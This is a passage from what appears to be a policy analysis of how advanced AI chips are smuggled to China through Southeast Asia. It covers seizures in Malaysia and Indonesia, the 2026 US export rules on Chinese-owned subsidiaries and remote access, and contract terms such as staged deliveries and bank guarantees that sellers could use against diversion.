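Malaysia introduced its permit for shipping American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In October 2026 its officials intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). At $300,000 each, that would be about 40 servers, or 320 chips. The seizure is small compared with the 2,400 chips in the shell company case, but Malaysian customs officers can open a crate on suspicion, which BIS can't do. In November, a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

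In February 2025 Singapore used its ordinary fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. Epoch AI attributes about 5,600 H100s to one of the alleged schemes. Prosecutors don't have to enforce American export rules in such cases, because lying to a seller is already a crime in Singapore. The same approach should work in most countries, as long as the seller made the buyer name an end user in writing.

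Indonesian police have gone further. Early in 2026, at the FBI's request, they searched the local arm of Megaspeed, the cloud company whose imports exceeded the number of chips Nvidia could count. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that they found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips. An unnamed senior official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone on to China, possibly by private jet.

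Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. The empty racks are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that it has identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, unless the chips were at other sites. The private jet seems unlikely to have been the main route, since an eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and the gap was about 50,000 chips. Still, a single visit produced evidence that American officials had no power to search for.

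### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can also buy chips openly through a subsidiary in another country. BIS has required a license for such sales since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is, but for about a year many exporters weren't sure whether the rule still applied.

The confusion began in January 2025, when the Biden administration moved the license requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce that scheme, and exporters asked whether the older rule on Chinese-owned companies still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it did, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Sellers need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters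 in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Legitimate data center operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) relays a claim that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had reached Chinese firms through this loophole. If that is roughly right, the number is comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China, which doesn't count chips that stay abroad. Perfect serial-number records would have shown these chips at the locations listed in the paperwork, but not who owned the buyers.

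The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 also covers companies that rent chips instead of buying them, which export law had mostly left alone until then. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about

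1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

### China's position

Chinese law gives an American investigator almost no help in tracing chips. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so the police there have no reason to ask a dealer in Shenzhen where the stock came from. A dealer who helped the investigator might break Chinese law, because the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give foreign law enforcement agencies data stored in China without official approval.

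American inspectors visit buyers in China, but China's commerce ministry has to agree to each visit. In 2022 BIS gained some leverage. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* explains that the United States may tighten the limits on a company if its government prevents an end-use check. Beijing then allowed more visits, and by the end of that year BIS had taken about 25 Chinese firms off its list of buyers it couldn't verify. The threat worked because those firms wanted to keep buying American goods legally. It would do little to sway a buyer of smuggled chips, which has no legal supply to lose.

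The Chinese government is also wary of chips that can report where they are. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location checks. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Soon afterward, China restricted imports of the H20, although the US government had just allowed exports to resume.

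Nvidia said the features in that dispute didn't exist, and Beijing would probably object more strongly to real ones that American law required. This matters most for legal sales to China, such as the H200s that Washington now licenses. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2026), those licenses limit shipments to half of what the maker sells of that product in the United States, and the buyer must screen its remote users. Sellers can put both conditions in writing, but checking on the remote users would require access that Beijing controls.

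### Who wants the trace to succeed

Guns and chips differ most in what a foreign government gains by helping with a trace. A gun in Mexico endangers Mexicans, so their government sends the serial number to ATF. To help with a trace, Serbia had to expose one of its own brokers, but it could also drop the broker and present itself as a responsible exporter. An H100 in Shenzhen is an asset to China, and helping the United States trace it would only make the next one harder to get.

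Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand fall between these positions. They profit from data centers and the server trade, and diverted chips do them no direct harm, so their reason to help comes almost entirely from Washington. Under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

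The pressure is already holding up investment. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centers in Malaysia had stalled even before the rule came out (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The day after BIS announced the rule, Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers and told CNBC, "We don’t want to be a hub for transshipment" (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

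Help that a government gives under threat may not last. Most of these promises date from a few weeks in November 2026, when the Megaspeed affair was in the headlines and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job over it. A government can also announce a review and then not look very hard. BIS could test the promises by giving each government a list of serial numbers and the addresses where the chips should be, then publishing how many answers came back and how quickly. No such figures exist for chips. The obvious comparison would be the 30 percent that UN panels got for guns.

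### What a seller can demand

A seller can set terms for a sale without a foreign government's permission. Before it ships anything, it can require the buyer to disclose its ultimate owner, accept inspections and location pings, record the serial number of every board on delivery, and report any resale. Buyers in Malaysia or Indonesia that want the next generation of Nvidia's chips have a strong reason to agree.

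These terms have to apply after delivery too. The order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to a report in The Information that Epoch AI quotes. The chips still left for China some weeks later. A smuggler who can rent a building for a month or two can probably pass a single visit at installation.

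Delivering a large order in stages would help. If the seller shipped 2,400 chips in batches of 240, and sent each new batch only after the earlier chips had answered pings for three months, a buyer who diverted the first batch would not receive the other nine. A smuggler could still wait for the last delivery and then move all the chips, so the checks would have to continue after that.

The bigger weakness is enforcement. A seller can sue a buyer that breaks its contract, but in a foreign court, against a shell company with no assets. With a bank guarantee, the buyer's bank would promise to pay the seller if the buyer couldn't show that the chips were still in place, so the seller could collect without a trial or the local police. Since a smuggled $300,000 server can sell for $150,000 to $300,000 more than its price, the guarantee would need to be at least $150,000 to remove most of the temptation.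 If the bank charged 2 percent a year, an honest buyer would pay $3,000 a year for each server. A company registered last month would struggle to get a guarantee, which would also be a useful check.

Few sellers will ask for such terms while a competitor offers the same server without them. BIS could solve this by writing the terms into the licenses that shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries now require.
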